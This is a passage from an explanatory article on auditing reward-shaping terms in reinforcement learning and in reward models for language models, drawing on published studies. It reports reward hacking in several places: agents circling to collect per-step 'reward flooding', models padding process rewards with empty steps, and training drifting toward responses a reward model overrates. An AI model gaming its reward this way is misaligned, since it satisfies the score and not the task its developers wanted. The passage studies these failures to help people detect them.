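| Replace the term with a potential-based version | The term helps by changing the goal, not by guiding learning |

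Wang and colleagues trained the unshaped agents for 50% more episodes. Success on the large DoorKey board rose only from 2.3% to 4.7%, so a moderate amount of extra training does not replace shaping there. Extra training helped more with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose standard reward already gives feedback at every step. Training for 1,600 episodes instead of 1,000 raised its average return from 453 to 882, while none of the rewards that a language model wrote for it raised the return above 525. Someone who compared those rewards only with the shorter run would have credited the new terms with a gain much smaller than the one from extra training.

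The number of runs an auditor needs also varies by task. Wang and colleagues trained agents on five rewards written by a language model, using the same five random seeds for each reward. On the large DoorKey board, the choice of reward explained an estimated 96% of the variation in success. For Hopper it explained about 7%, so comparing one run with a term and one without it would mostly measure luck. Both estimates are rough because each comes from only 25 runs.

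Fading separates terms that agents need throughout from those they need only to get started. If the score holds up after the term has gone, the agent no longer needs it. If the score drops, the term may express part of the goal, or the fade may have been too fast. Behboudian and colleagues reduced the influence of advice in equal steps, over 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good advice on their smallest grid. They chose these speeds knowing which advice was bad. An auditor doesn't know this, so it makes sense to try several speeds. Fading may also be unnecessary. In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, agents did no worse without the fade.

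### What "it helped in our runs" means

Designers often defend a term by saying it helped when they tried it. Booth and colleagues tested how well such experience applies to other learners. They trained Q-learning agents in the Hungry-Thirsty grid on 5,196 reward functions, running each ten times, and ranked the functions by how many training steps the agents spent not hungry. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the functions again.

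They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is roughly the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0.

| Settings compared | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |

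With a τ of 0.07, a reward function that did better than another at a discount factor of 0.8 had about a 53% chance of also doing better at 0.99. One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was fed and not thirsty, and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 runs, its agents averaged about 94,000 fed steps with a discount factor of 0.8 but about 13,000 with 0.99.

These correlations probably overstate how unpredictable sensible rewards are. Averages over ten runs are noisy, and many of the 5,196 functions do not express the task properly, so changing the discount factor can change which policy earns the most reward. But the rankings were also unstable among better rewards. Booth and colleagues took 107 expert-written functions that encoded the right policy in the easier layouts and trained four algorithms on each. The correlations between algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. For two of the four algorithms,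 the best reward was 1 for being fed and 0 otherwise. That reward had done very poorly in the original search by Singh and colleagues.

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, design a reward for the grid. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and those who trained the best agents earned a bonus. Shaping was unnecessary because all the available algorithms could learn from a plain reward for being fed, but 97% of the participants used it.

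Of the 30 final rewards, 16 (53%) failed to encode the task in at least some layouts. One participant gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of these, and 1 for being neither. This reward works when food and water are in neighbouring corners. When they are in opposite corners, the policy that earns the most reward is to stay hungry and keep drinking. A designer who tested only the easier layouts would have missed this problem.

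Many participants also threw away rewards that were better than the ones they submitted. Booth and colleagues used three standard algorithms to test every reward that each person had tried. They counted a final reward as overfitted if one of the person's discarded rewards beat it by at least 20,000 fed steps with at least one algorithm. This was true of 15 of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked in the easier layouts. One person discarded a reward that averaged 138,092 fed steps with one algorithm and submitted one that averaged 1,031. The test did not use the participants' own algorithms and settings, so some of the final rewards may have been good choices for the setups their designers used.

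A designer's report that a term helped in past runs is therefore evidence about a particular combination of reward, algorithm and settings. It justifies testing the term before deleting it, but not keeping the term after switching to another algorithm. The evidence is weaker still if the designers never trained an agent without the term, because people clearly add shaping they don't need. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting that helps a particular algorithm learn. An auditor can then judge every version of the second reward against the first.

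### A humanoid robot with two kinds of shaping

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues ran a substitution test on a simulated humanoid robot learning to run. The baseline rewarded the robot for moving and turning at the commanded speeds, and penalised jerky movement, high forces and ending an episode early, for example by tipping over. The researchers tested three common shaping terms, which reward an upright body, a height of 0.6 metres, and straight, symmetrical legs. One group of agents received these terms directly at every step, a second received them in potential-based form, with each reward serving as the potential, and a third trained on the baseline alone. Each group had ten runs, and the researchers scored all three groups by the baseline reward only.

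Training with potential-based shaping, direct shaping and no shaping led to similar scores. Potential-based shaping was slightly faster and ended slightly higher, while direct shaping ended slightly below no shaping. The variance between runs was 0.95 with potential-based shaping, 1.91 with direct shaping and 2.03 with no shaping.

Robots trained without shaping tended to run with their legs turned inward, and their runs often ended early in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected this. The baseline reward did not measure how natural the gait looked, so the researchers found the problem by watching the robots. An auditor who looked only at the score might conclude that the direct terms were useless or mildly harmful. An ablation can justify removing a term only if the score measures whatever the term might be protecting.

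When potential-based shaping replaced direct shaping, the robot's average running height rose from 0.596 metres, very close to the 0.6-metre target, to 0.639 metres, and its score rose slightly. If the designers chose the target only as a hint, the direct term was holding the robot too low. If they needed the robot to run at that height, for example to fit under something, the direct term was right and should have been part of the baseline.

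Jeon and colleagues also varied the weight of each shaping term from a tenth of its chosen value to ten times that value. When the terms were added directly to the reward, large weights made agents prioritise them over running. This was especially true of the reward for staying upright, because a running body naturally leans and sways. The potential-based versions were much less sensitive to the weight. A weight sweep is a useful test in itself, because doubling the weight of a term that only guides learning should not change the final behaviour much.

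The substitution was not exact, because Jeon and colleagues left the discount out of the shaping term to make training more stable. As in Parr's example of the agent that waits next to the goal, this adds (1 − γ)Φ to the reward at every step. The learner's discount factor was 0.99, so about 1% of each potential remained as an ordinary reward. With the weights they used, this reward was between 1/500 and 1/100 as strong as the direct terms. That is probably too little to explain the results, but the theorem no longer guarantees that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

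### Rewards written by language models

Language models now write reward code, so auditors face more strange terms and have no designer to ask about them. Wang and colleagues had Claude Haiku, a small language model, write shaping code from a description of each task. On the large DoorKey board, its first attempts raised average success from 2.3% to 58.3%, but results varied greatly between reward functions. In LavaGap, where the agent must avoid lava, its first attempts lowered success from 64.4% to 38.2%.

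Two faults were common. One was misreading the interface, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for actions. The other was what Wang and colleagues call "reward flooding", in which small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One program gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time.

Their automatic check looks for this pattern in a short trial run. It raises a warning if the average training reward is above 0.5 but success is below 20%, and the language model then revises its code. After up to three revisions, success on the large DoorKey board reached 97.6%. In KeyCorridor, another task with a locked door, it reached 86.7%, compared with 31.2% for first attempts.

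The warnings themselves may have contributed little to the improvement. When the researchers removed them but kept a general list of common faults in the prompt, success was 87.6% and 70.7%, and ten runs were too few to rule out chance as the cause of the difference from the results with warnings. With only the raw results and no list, success fell to 68.6% and 11.5%. In a stricter test, the researchers gave first attempts the same detailed instructions as revisions, and none of the six comparisons, across three language models and two tasks, showed a clear benefit from revising.

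The check also produces false alarms. An agent that is still learning can collect a lot of shaping reward before it first succeeds, which looks the same as flooding. In three runs on KeyCorridor, removing the check raised success from 71% to 100%. The walking and running robots have returns in the thousands but no definition of success, so the program recorded their success as zero and raised the alarm every time. As a result, the language model kept deleting useful terms. An auditor should treat high reward with low success as a reason to watch the agent, not as proof of a bug.

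Watching the robot's behaviour helps automated reward designers too. *RDA* (2026) describes a system that improves its reward code between rounds of training. In tests on two robot tasks, starting each round from the best earlier policy raised success from 0.50 to 0.55, and letting the system also analyse images of the robot's behaviour raised it to 0.83.

Revisions rarely show which term caused the problem. In one of the DoorKey examples, the language model removed a reward for every step the agent held the key and added a bonus for exploring new areas. Success in the trial run rose from 29% to 67%, but either change could have caused the increase. To find out, an auditor would have to make one change at a time. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025), removing only the terms that an automated designer had rated most uncertain reduced performance by 19%, 83% and 51% in three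 cases, even though those terms would have been natural candidates for deletion.

### Records that make the test possible

An auditor can run these tests only if the designers kept certain records. The most basic is a separate log of each term's contribution at every stage of training. Jeon and colleagues had such a log and could see that agents quickly pushed the direct shaping terms to their maximum, while the potential-based terms stayed centred on zero. A log of the total reward would have hidden this. Separate logging can take some work. In Verma's training software, the reward function received only the text of each attempt and the correct answer, so the code had to work out the number of searches from the text.

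Designers should also record what each term is for and when to remove it. A note beside the lane-change penalty in the driving survey, such as "stops an untrained car from weaving; remove once it holds its lane", would have settled whether the penalty was shaping and given the auditor a claim to test. A history of earlier versions is also useful because it shows how many rewards the designers tried, which learner they used and whether they ever trained without the term. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 practitioners said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error, so most rewards have such a history, even if nobody recorded it.

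Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a standard document for such information. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) had introduced the idea as a companion to model cards and datasheets, which document trained models and their data. A Reward Report has six sections, and several of its questions would help an auditor:

- Which measures are in the reward, and which did the designers use for tuning but leave out?
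- How did the designers decide the scale of each term?
- What cases of reward hacking are already known in this field, and how does the system avoid them?
- Which engineering tricks have a surprisingly strong effect on performance?
- How does behaviour change under alternative specifications?

A Reward Report also lists events that should trigger a review and includes a log of what changed and why. Gilbert and colleagues wrote examples for a chatbot, a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic controller. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) later presented Reward Reports as a model for documents that follow a system after its release. But the questions in a Reward Report mostly concern the reward as a whole, so a designer could answer them without saying whether a particular term states the goal or only helps learning. Adding a line for each term that gives its purpose,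 the evidence for it and the condition for removing it would fill this gap.

### When retraining costs too much

Retraining a small system takes little time. A training run for the humanoid robot took about 30 minutes on one desktop computer, so the main comparison of 30 runs needed about 15 hours. The number of runs grows quickly with the number of terms. Testing five terms by removing one at a time means training six versions, or 60 runs with ten seeds. Testing every combination, which would catch terms that can replace each other, takes 32 versions and 320 runs.

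Retraining can take too long even in the Hungry-Thirsty grid. Booth and colleagues needed between 3 and 11 minutes for a single run with one of the neural-network algorithms. Testing all 5,196 rewards ten times with three such algorithms would have taken a single machine between about 11 months and more than three years, so they tested only 107. Verma planned to remove the terms of the search reward one at a time. The run without the reward for grounding (basing answers on the retrieved text) ran out of memory at about step 618, the run without the cost penalty stopped at about step 250, and the third had not started. Verma treats the first run as moderate evidence that the grounding reward is essential and draws no conclusion about the other two terms.

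With a large language model, even one extra training run may be infeasible. The auditor can first use algebra and comparisons of outcomes to narrow the list of terms to test, since a term that is exactly potential-based needs no test for harm. The auditor can then check the remaining terms with tests that take less compute but provide weaker evidence.

One option is to retrain a smaller model with the same reward. This can reveal an obvious fault, such as a reward for empty steps, but the results of Booth and colleagues suggest that a term's benefit may not carry over to another learner. If Sorg and colleagues are right that stronger agents need less help from the reward, a small model will tend to make shaping look more necessary than it is for the large model. The small model may also be too weak to find a loophole that the large one would exploit.

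Auditors can also take a copy of the large model saved late in training and continue training it briefly, once with the term and once without it. This shows whether the model still needs the term, but not whether it needed the term earlier. A short run can also miss slow changes, and behavior already learned from the term may persist after the term is removed.

The test that takes the least compute requires no training. The auditor takes several saved responses to the same prompt, recalculates their rewards without the term and checks which response now comes first. OpenAI used a similar method when searching for the source of the goblins. If the order almost never changes, the term probably had little effect at that stage, although some training methods also respond to the size of the gaps between scores. If the order often changes, people can read the responses that the term favoured and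 judge whether they are better.

When none of these tests settles the matter, the designers can still limit the damage a term could do by converting it to the potential-based form. Jeon and colleagues recommend this form wherever possible and point out that any reward that depends only on the state is easy to convert. The conversion removes the term's influence on which policy is best, so it suits a term whose only stated purpose is to help learning but is a poor choice for one that states part of the goal.

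## How shaping gets into learned rewards

Unlike a reward written by hand, a learned reward can contain shaping that nobody decided to add, because a shaped reward often fits the training data as well as an unshaped one. An odd pattern in a learned reward may therefore be harmless even if no designer can explain it. How likely this is depends on the data and on whether the reward scores single steps or whole results.

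### Learning from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain an expert's recorded behaviour. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the best policy, so a perfect expert would behave the same with or without it, and no one could infer the potential from the recordings. Recordings of an expert who sometimes picks worse actions contain more information about the reward, because the frequency of each mistake shows how bad it is. But Skalse and colleagues prove, for two common models of such an expert, that even unlimited recordings leave the potential undetermined.

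This ambiguity does no harm while the environment stays the same, but *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) points out that it can when the environment changes. The guarantee for potential-based shaping assumes that the shaping term depends on the state the agent actually reaches, but a learned reward that takes only the current state and action as input can reflect only where each action led during training.

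Suppose an agent stands on a square with a potential of 2. To its left is a doorway (potential 5), and to its right is a dead end (potential 1). Without discounting, shaping adds 3 for going left and −1 for going right. If the doorway and the dead end swap places, a term calculated from the new state adds 3 for going right, but the learned reward still adds 3 for going left, into the dead end.

The method that Fu and colleagues propose tries to collect the shaping in a separate part of the reward. It trains a policy together with a classifier that tells the expert's moves from the policy's. The classifier estimates the probability that a move came from the expert as e^f / (e^f + π), where π is the policy's probability of making that move and

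f = g(state) + γh(next state) − h(state)

Both g and h are neural networks. Since h enters the formula as a potential, it can account for the shaping, and the designers keep only g as the reward. Fu and colleagues prove that a fully trained g equals the true reward plus a constant if the expert acts optimally, apart from a standard kind of randomness, and three further conditions hold:

- The true reward depends only on the state, not on the action.
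- Every action has a single, certain outcome.
- A chain of states links any two states, and for each neighbouring pair in the chain there is some state from which the agent can reach either in one step.

The last condition is easy to overlook. On a chessboard where the agent must move to an adjacent square at every step, white squares lead only to black ones and vice versa, so no chain links the two colours. A learned reward could add 1 on every black square without changing the expert's behaviour, since the expert lands on black every second step whatever it does. If a later version of the agent could stand still, this reward would encourage it to stay on a black square.

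In a random world with 16 states, the method recovered the true reward when g could depend only on the state. When g could also depend on the action, the method learned a shaped reward, and a policy based on that reward did little better than random after the researchers changed the world. The researchers also trained a four-legged robot to run, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. With the state-only reward, the altered robot learned to crawl forward and scored 130.3. It scored 315.5 with the true reward and −58.8 with a policy copied from the original robot.

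Restricting g to states can lower performance when the true reward depends on more than the state. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the state-only version scored 891.9 and the unrestricted version 1,839.8, with no change to the robot. HalfCheetah's reward penalizes forceful actions, which breaks the first condition and may explain the gap.

### When people judge decisions instead of outcomes

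Designers can also learn a reward from people's comparisons of short fragments of behaviour. In principle, these comparisons can reveal a shaping potential Φ, because shaping adds γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state) to the total reward of an n-step fragment, and this amount differs between fragments that start or end in different places. But they can reveal it only if people prefer the fragment with more total reward, and people may not judge that way.

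*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an agent loses 1 point per step. In one fragment of behaviour it takes two steps towards its goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both fragments have a total reward of −2, but most people would prefer the first. They seem to judge by regret, which is how much the agent's choices reduced the return it could still have achieved. Earlier work by Knox and others found that regret describes human preferences better than total reward does.

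The regret of a single action is the negative of its advantage:

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

where V\*(s) is the highest return available from state s. The advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. If people judge by regret, a reward model trained on the usual assumption learns the advantage instead of the reward. When outcomes are certain, the advantage equals r + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s), which is the true reward plus shaping with V\* as the potential. Ng and colleagues recommended this potential, but here nobody chose it.

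In Klassen's row of four positions, the highest returns available are 97, 98, 99 and 100, so a perfectly learned advantage looks like this:

| Move | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right, not into the goal | −1 | 0 |
| Right, into the goal | 100 | 0 |
| Left | −1 | −2 |

The learned reward gives nothing for reaching the goal, but the best policy is unchanged, and the agent can tell from each reward whether its last move was right. An auditor who notices the missing goal reward might wrongly conclude that the reward model failed to learn the task. In 100 small simulated worlds, Q-learning learned faster from an estimated advantage than from the true reward.

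Errors in the estimate can still do serious harm. Fragments usually have the same length, so training can't correct a constant error added to every step's reward. If the learned rewards in Klassen's row are all 1.5 too high, a step right earns 1.5 and a step left earns -0.5. The agent then gains 1 point each time it goes back and forth, so it never finishes.

An auditor can look for this fault by finding the loop with the highest total reward. If that total is positive, the agent gets the most reward by never finishing, and if it is negative, by finishing. Knox and colleagues compared training an agent on the learned function with always picking the action the function scores highest. Performance differed in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which approach would do better in 73 of those 75.

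Another suggested remedy is to include fragments that continue past the end of an episode, where every further step earns 0. This moved the learned values closer to the correct level, but not all the way. The experiments used simulated preferences based on regret, so they don't show how often the problem occurs with real people. An auditor who suspects this kind of shaping can try to remove it with Jenner and Gleave's preprocessing method.

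### One score for a whole response

Most reward models for language models give one score to a finished response. The starting state is then the prompt, and every response ends in a final state with a potential of zero. A potential-based term would therefore add the same amount, −Φ(prompt), to the return of every response to that prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the preferences between responses nor the best policy.

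A reward model's preference between two responses to the same prompt cannot be harmless shaping. If the model gives a response with bullet points 0.2 more reward than an equally good one without them, that bonus changes which response scores highest. The preference may still be useful or wanted, but the auditor can't excuse it as potential-based shaping.

A difference of 0.2 sounds small, and under the Bradley-Terry model it means that judges would choose the favoured response only 55% of the time. Training can make it much larger. Developers usually subtract a penalty of strength β for moving away from a reference model, normally the language model before this stage of training. The best policy then gives each response y a probability proportional to

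π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where π_ref is the reference model's probability. A bonus of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the favoured response by e^(0.2/β). The table shows what happens to a type of response that would otherwise make up 10% of the total.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 54.6 | 86% |

These figures assume that training reaches the best policy, and a shorter run would have a smaller effect. Other training methods can enlarge a small bonus in a different way. The method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model, generates 16 responses to each prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If all 16 are correct and half of them earn an extra 0.01 for style, the responses with the bonus score 1 and the others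 score −1, as if only those with the bonus had been correct. A tiny bonus can therefore have as much influence on easy prompts as correctness has on harder ones.

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) states that its response-level bonus preserves the set of best policies. The bonus rewards good reasoning, but only if the answer is correct:

reward = correct × (0.8 + 0.2 × σ(quality))

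A wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one at least 0.8, so a model that can always answer correctly should do so. But the bonus still shrinks the set of best policies, because correct responses are no longer all equally good, as they would be under a reward for correctness alone. The bonus can also reduce accuracy when the model is unsure. A style of reasoning that is right 80% of the time, with a σ of 0.9, earns 0.784 on average, which is more than the 0.774 earned by a style that is right 90% of the time with a σ of 0.3.

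In the paper's experiments, accuracy was higher with the bonus than with a reward for correctness alone. One model averaged 46.0% on five mathematics tests with the bonus, compared with 44.0% without it. This is good evidence that the bonus helped these models learn, but an auditor should still treat it as a term that can change which policy is best.

Conversations are an exception to the single-score argument, because a response may not be the last one. People may prefer a clarifying question because it leads to a better answer next. Knox and colleagues suggest that the reward models behind early chatbots such as ChatGPT learned this kind of advantage. Developers trained these chatbots to maximise the score of each response separately, which is the right way to use an advantage. Maximising the total score over a conversation would be riskier. The constant added to each score is again arbitrary,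 and if most scores were positive, the chatbot would benefit from making conversations longer.

### Shaping between tokens and steps

Shaping has more room to hide when a reward scores individual tokens or steps. Direct preference optimization, for example, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but the trained model still implies a reward for each token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that at the optimum

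β log(π / π_ref) = r + V\*(next state) − V\*(state)

Here π is the trained model's probability for the token, and V\* is the highest return available from the text so far, including the penalty for diverging from the reference model. Suppose only the finished response earns a reward, but writing "However" raises V\* from 0.5 to 1.5 because a correction usually follows. The word then scores 1, although nobody wants it for its own sake. An auditor who listed the highest-scoring tokens could mistake "However" for a verbal habit like the goblins. Adding up the scores over each complete response avoids this mistake, because the shaping contributes the same amount to the total for every response to the same prompt.

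Process rewards can contain shaping in the same way. The chance of reaching the right answer from a partial solution is a natural score for that solution, and it makes a good potential. If a step leaves this chance unchanged at 30%, the shaping reward is zero. The process rewards that models exploited by adding empty steps were sums of scores like these, not of the changes in them.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the usual conditions on discounting and endings to process rewards, and lets the potential depend on everything that has happened so far. *SHAPE* (2026) also bases its process reward on a potential for partial solutions, but makes the discount depend on length, so an auditor should not assume that the usual guarantee covers this reward. Wang and colleagues note that a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't be collected repeatedly but can still change which trajectory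 scores highest.

*Length Value Model* (2026) describes a term that resembles a length penalty but doesn't favor shorter responses overall. A network predicts how much text remains, as a number between −1 (a great deal) and 0 (finished). When this number is used as a potential, tokens that bring the end closer get more reward. But if the prompt has a potential of −0.6, the discounted shaping rewards add up to 0.6 for every response, whatever its length, whereas a true per-token penalty would give shorter responses a higher total.

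The paper did not train a model with this term, and anyone who does will have to check that the term's discount matches the one used in training. Developers of language models usually don't discount rewards. If the shaping term still used a discount of 0.999, each token would add extra reward equal to 0.001 times the size of the next potential. With an average potential of −0.5, this adds 0.5 over 1,000 tokens, so a term that seems to favour brevity would reward longer responses.

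In *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) spread a reward model's single score over the tokens of a response. They set each token's share by hiding parts of the response and estimating how much the score depends on that token. They present this as potential-based shaping, although the shares depend on the complete response and not just on the text so far. A simpler argument is that, without discounting, shares that add up to the original score leave the return unchanged, along with any fault in that score.

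With SHAP, one of the two explanation methods they tested, the trained model's win rate against its starting version rose from 48.7% to 54.0% on one dataset but fell from 57.6% to 53.8% on another. A tuned combination of the two methods improved the win rate on both datasets.

### Terms that correct a bias or add a requirement

An odd preference between whole responses may correct a bias elsewhere in the reward. Suppose a reward model gives an extra 0.1 for every 100 tokens, regardless of content. A penalty of 0.1 per 100 tokens cancels this bias, although on its own it seems to penalize detail. The auditor has to judge the two together, because deleting the penalty would bring the bias back, and keeping it after switching to an unbiased reward model would make responses too short.

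Developers can sometimes prevent length bias instead. When DeepSeek built the 66,000 comparisons for its helpfulness reward model, it kept the lengths of preferred and rejected responses similar across the dataset. This makes the reward model less likely to learn that longer is better, so a length penalty may be unnecessary.

Other terms enforce a requirement that the main reward doesn't measure. An early version of DeepSeek's model, trained without such a term, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. DeepSeek then added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this made the model slightly less accurate, but DeepSeek kept the term because people prefer readable reasoning.

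Other research suggests that the loss of accuracy is a real effect of the requirement. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that a model solved more mathematics problems when it could mix English and Chinese than when it had to use one language. *Think Natively* (2025) reports that removing a similar term from the reward of a model meant to reason in the user's language raised accuracy, but the model then answered every question in English. An auditor who judged the term by accuracy alone would have deleted it, even though it made the model useful to people who don't read English.

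A length penalty can reduce a model's accuracy. *Length Value Model* compares a reasoning model with a version trained further with such a penalty. Average length fell from 6,595 to 5,599 tokens, and accuracy on a mathematics competition fell from 60.00% to 51.25%. Steering the original model towards shorter text as it wrote gave 54.17% accuracy at almost the same reduced length, so brevity alone may not account for the whole loss. The designers may accept the result if they wanted lower costs, but if they added the penalty only to remove padding, it was too strong.

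A reward term for a side requirement can also help the model learn. *DeepDive* (2025) tested two such terms on a model that answers questions by searching the web. Accuracy stayed near 8% without a reward for correct formatting and was about 2 points higher throughout training with it. A penalty for redundant searches cut tool calls by roughly 14% and raised accuracy late in training.

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) shows mathematically that partial credit for format is less safe on hard problems. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong but well-formatted one earns 0.1. A way of reasoning that is right 2% of the time and well formatted 50% of the time earns 0.068 on average. One that is right 1% of the time but always well formatted earns 0.109, so training favours the less accurate one.

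### Learned rewards that fail with a new agent

Designers often judge a learned reward by the agent that trained alongside it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether such rewards could also train a new agent. They trained an agent and a reward model together using simulated comparisons, then froze the reward model and used it to train a second agent from scratch.

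On HalfCheetah, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the first agent practised between rounds of comparisons, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. More practice made the first agent better but the second one worse. With the most practice, nearly all the comparisons involved good running, so the reward model was trained on few examples of how a beginner improves. The researchers think this is why it gave poor guidance to an untrained agent.

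In a second test, agents earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. The first agent rarely left that room, so the reward model had little data about the other room and sometimes gave high rewards there by mistake. Some of the new agents did much better than the first, and almost as many did much worse, with returns close to zero. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the first, probably because the models made different mistakes.

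Potential-based shaping might slow a new agent's learning, but it can't explain why the agent settles on a worse policy. Retraining from scratch can therefore expose errors that the first agent's success hides. The evidence comes from simple simulations, and in one small grid world, more training did not make the new agents worse.

Testing the reward model on held-out data may not reveal the problem either. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) proves that a low enough average error on test data guarantees a good policy, but that for any fixed error, however small, some realistic data distributions allow a policy that does much worse than the best one. Training moves the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates, and these may be rare in the test data. The paper shows that similar problems remain when training penalizes the policy for moving away from a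 reference model.

The formula for the best policy shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a reward model is perfect except that it overrates one kind of response by 1 point, and the reference model gives this kind of response 0.1% of the time. The average error is 0.001, and a random sample of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of including none of the overrated ones. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of an overrated response by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises its share to about 96%. If the share had started at one in ten million, it would rise to about 0.2%.

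Training less against a reward model limits the effect of its faults. In the second stage of training its reasoning model, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

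## Finding out what a language reward model prefers

When a language reward model favours one of two responses to the same prompt, the preference can't be harmless shaping, so an auditor has to find it and then judge whether it is wanted, useful or a mistake. Most methods for finding these preferences only require submitting text and reading the score, but some require access to the network's weights or internal activity.

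### Scoring every one-word answer

One method is to ask a question with a one-word answer and score every possible answer. This is feasible because a language model reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), Christian, Kirk and colleagues did this with ten open reward models, whose vocabularies contain roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. Their main question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

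Two reward models from the same developer ranked the answers very differently. The one built on Google's language model Gemma 2 gave its top scores to variants of "love", "wonder" and "hope". The one built on Meta's Llama 3.2 put "freedom" first and ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model mostly to fragments of computer code.

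Christian and colleagues also compared the models with the users of EloEverything, a website where 12,515 people had made about 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and ideas. On average, two reward models agreed on about 78% of pairs (Kendall's τ of 0.55), while a reward model and the users agreed on about 65% (τ of 0.29). Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first out of more than 7,000 items, but another ranked "Sports bra" first. The users are volunteers who also saw pictures, so their disagreement with the models is weak evidence of a fault. The disagreement among the models matters more for an audit, because a preference found in one reward model may be absent from another with a similar purpose.

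The most worrying results concern groups of people. The website's users ranked "Black people" about 200th, but the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The Llama-based model scored "homosexuals" below "jihadists" as an answer to the question about the greatest thing ever. Christian and colleagues suspect that the models learn to mark down names of groups because those names appear disproportionately often in the unsafe responses that people reject.

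A search over answers of two and three tokens supports this explanation. The search used one model's gradients, so it required access to that model's weights. The lowest-scoring answers it found included the word "Jews" both when the question was about the greatest thing ever and when it was about the worst. A penalty on insults alone would not explain the low score for the greatest thing.

The wording of the question also affects the scores. Some answers, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well both when the question asked for the best thing ever and when it asked for the worst, so one ranking is not the reverse of the other. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones in most models. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word is, this effect remained significant in eight of the ten models for the worst thing ever, but in only two for the best.

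The method can rank every possible answer only when answers are very short, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than 16 billion two-token answers. Language models in training rarely give one-word answers, and Christian and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how these preferences would affect those models.

### Preferences that come from the base model

Developers usually make a reward model by further training an existing language model, so some of its preferences may predate its training on human comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested this on the same ten reward models with 54 versions of the question. They used psychologists' lists of words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", and about communion, such as "love" and "friends". The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher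 than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. On average, a Gemma-based model's top ten answers contained five communion words and no agency words, while a Llama-based model's contained 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

The same difference appears in the probabilities that the underlying language models give to these words. To compare two language models directly, the researchers scored each token by

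½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is its probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. The second factor alone would highlight tokens that neither model would ever write. For example, a token whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand gets 4.6 from that factor, while one that rises from 0.2 to 0.4 gets only 0.69. Weighting by the average probability reduces the first score to about 0.0002 and the second to 0.21.

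To check this measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to favour ten words about authority. The measure recovered those words better than the alternatives they tried. In the comparison between the original models, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both base models on identical data. The gap narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. Training on more data made it smaller, and about 100,000 comparisons largely removed the difference between Gemma and Llama. A third base model, Qwen, still differed from both after that much training.

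A reward model can inherit a strange preference from the language model it was trained from, so an auditor may find no source for it in the human comparisons. The designers cannot explain what the preference is for either, because their only decision was which language model to start from. Training a second reward model on the same data from a different base model would show whether the preference came from the base.

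### Changing one feature and rescoring

To test one feature of a longer response, an auditor can rewrite the response so that only that feature changes, then score both versions. OpenAI did not rewrite responses this way in its goblin audit. A language model can do the rewriting, but it tends to make other changes too, such as correcting spelling mistakes.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) adjusts for this by rewriting twice. The first rewrite changes the feature and the second changes it back. The auditor then compares the two rewrites and ignores the original, so any correction the rewriter makes every time appears in both.

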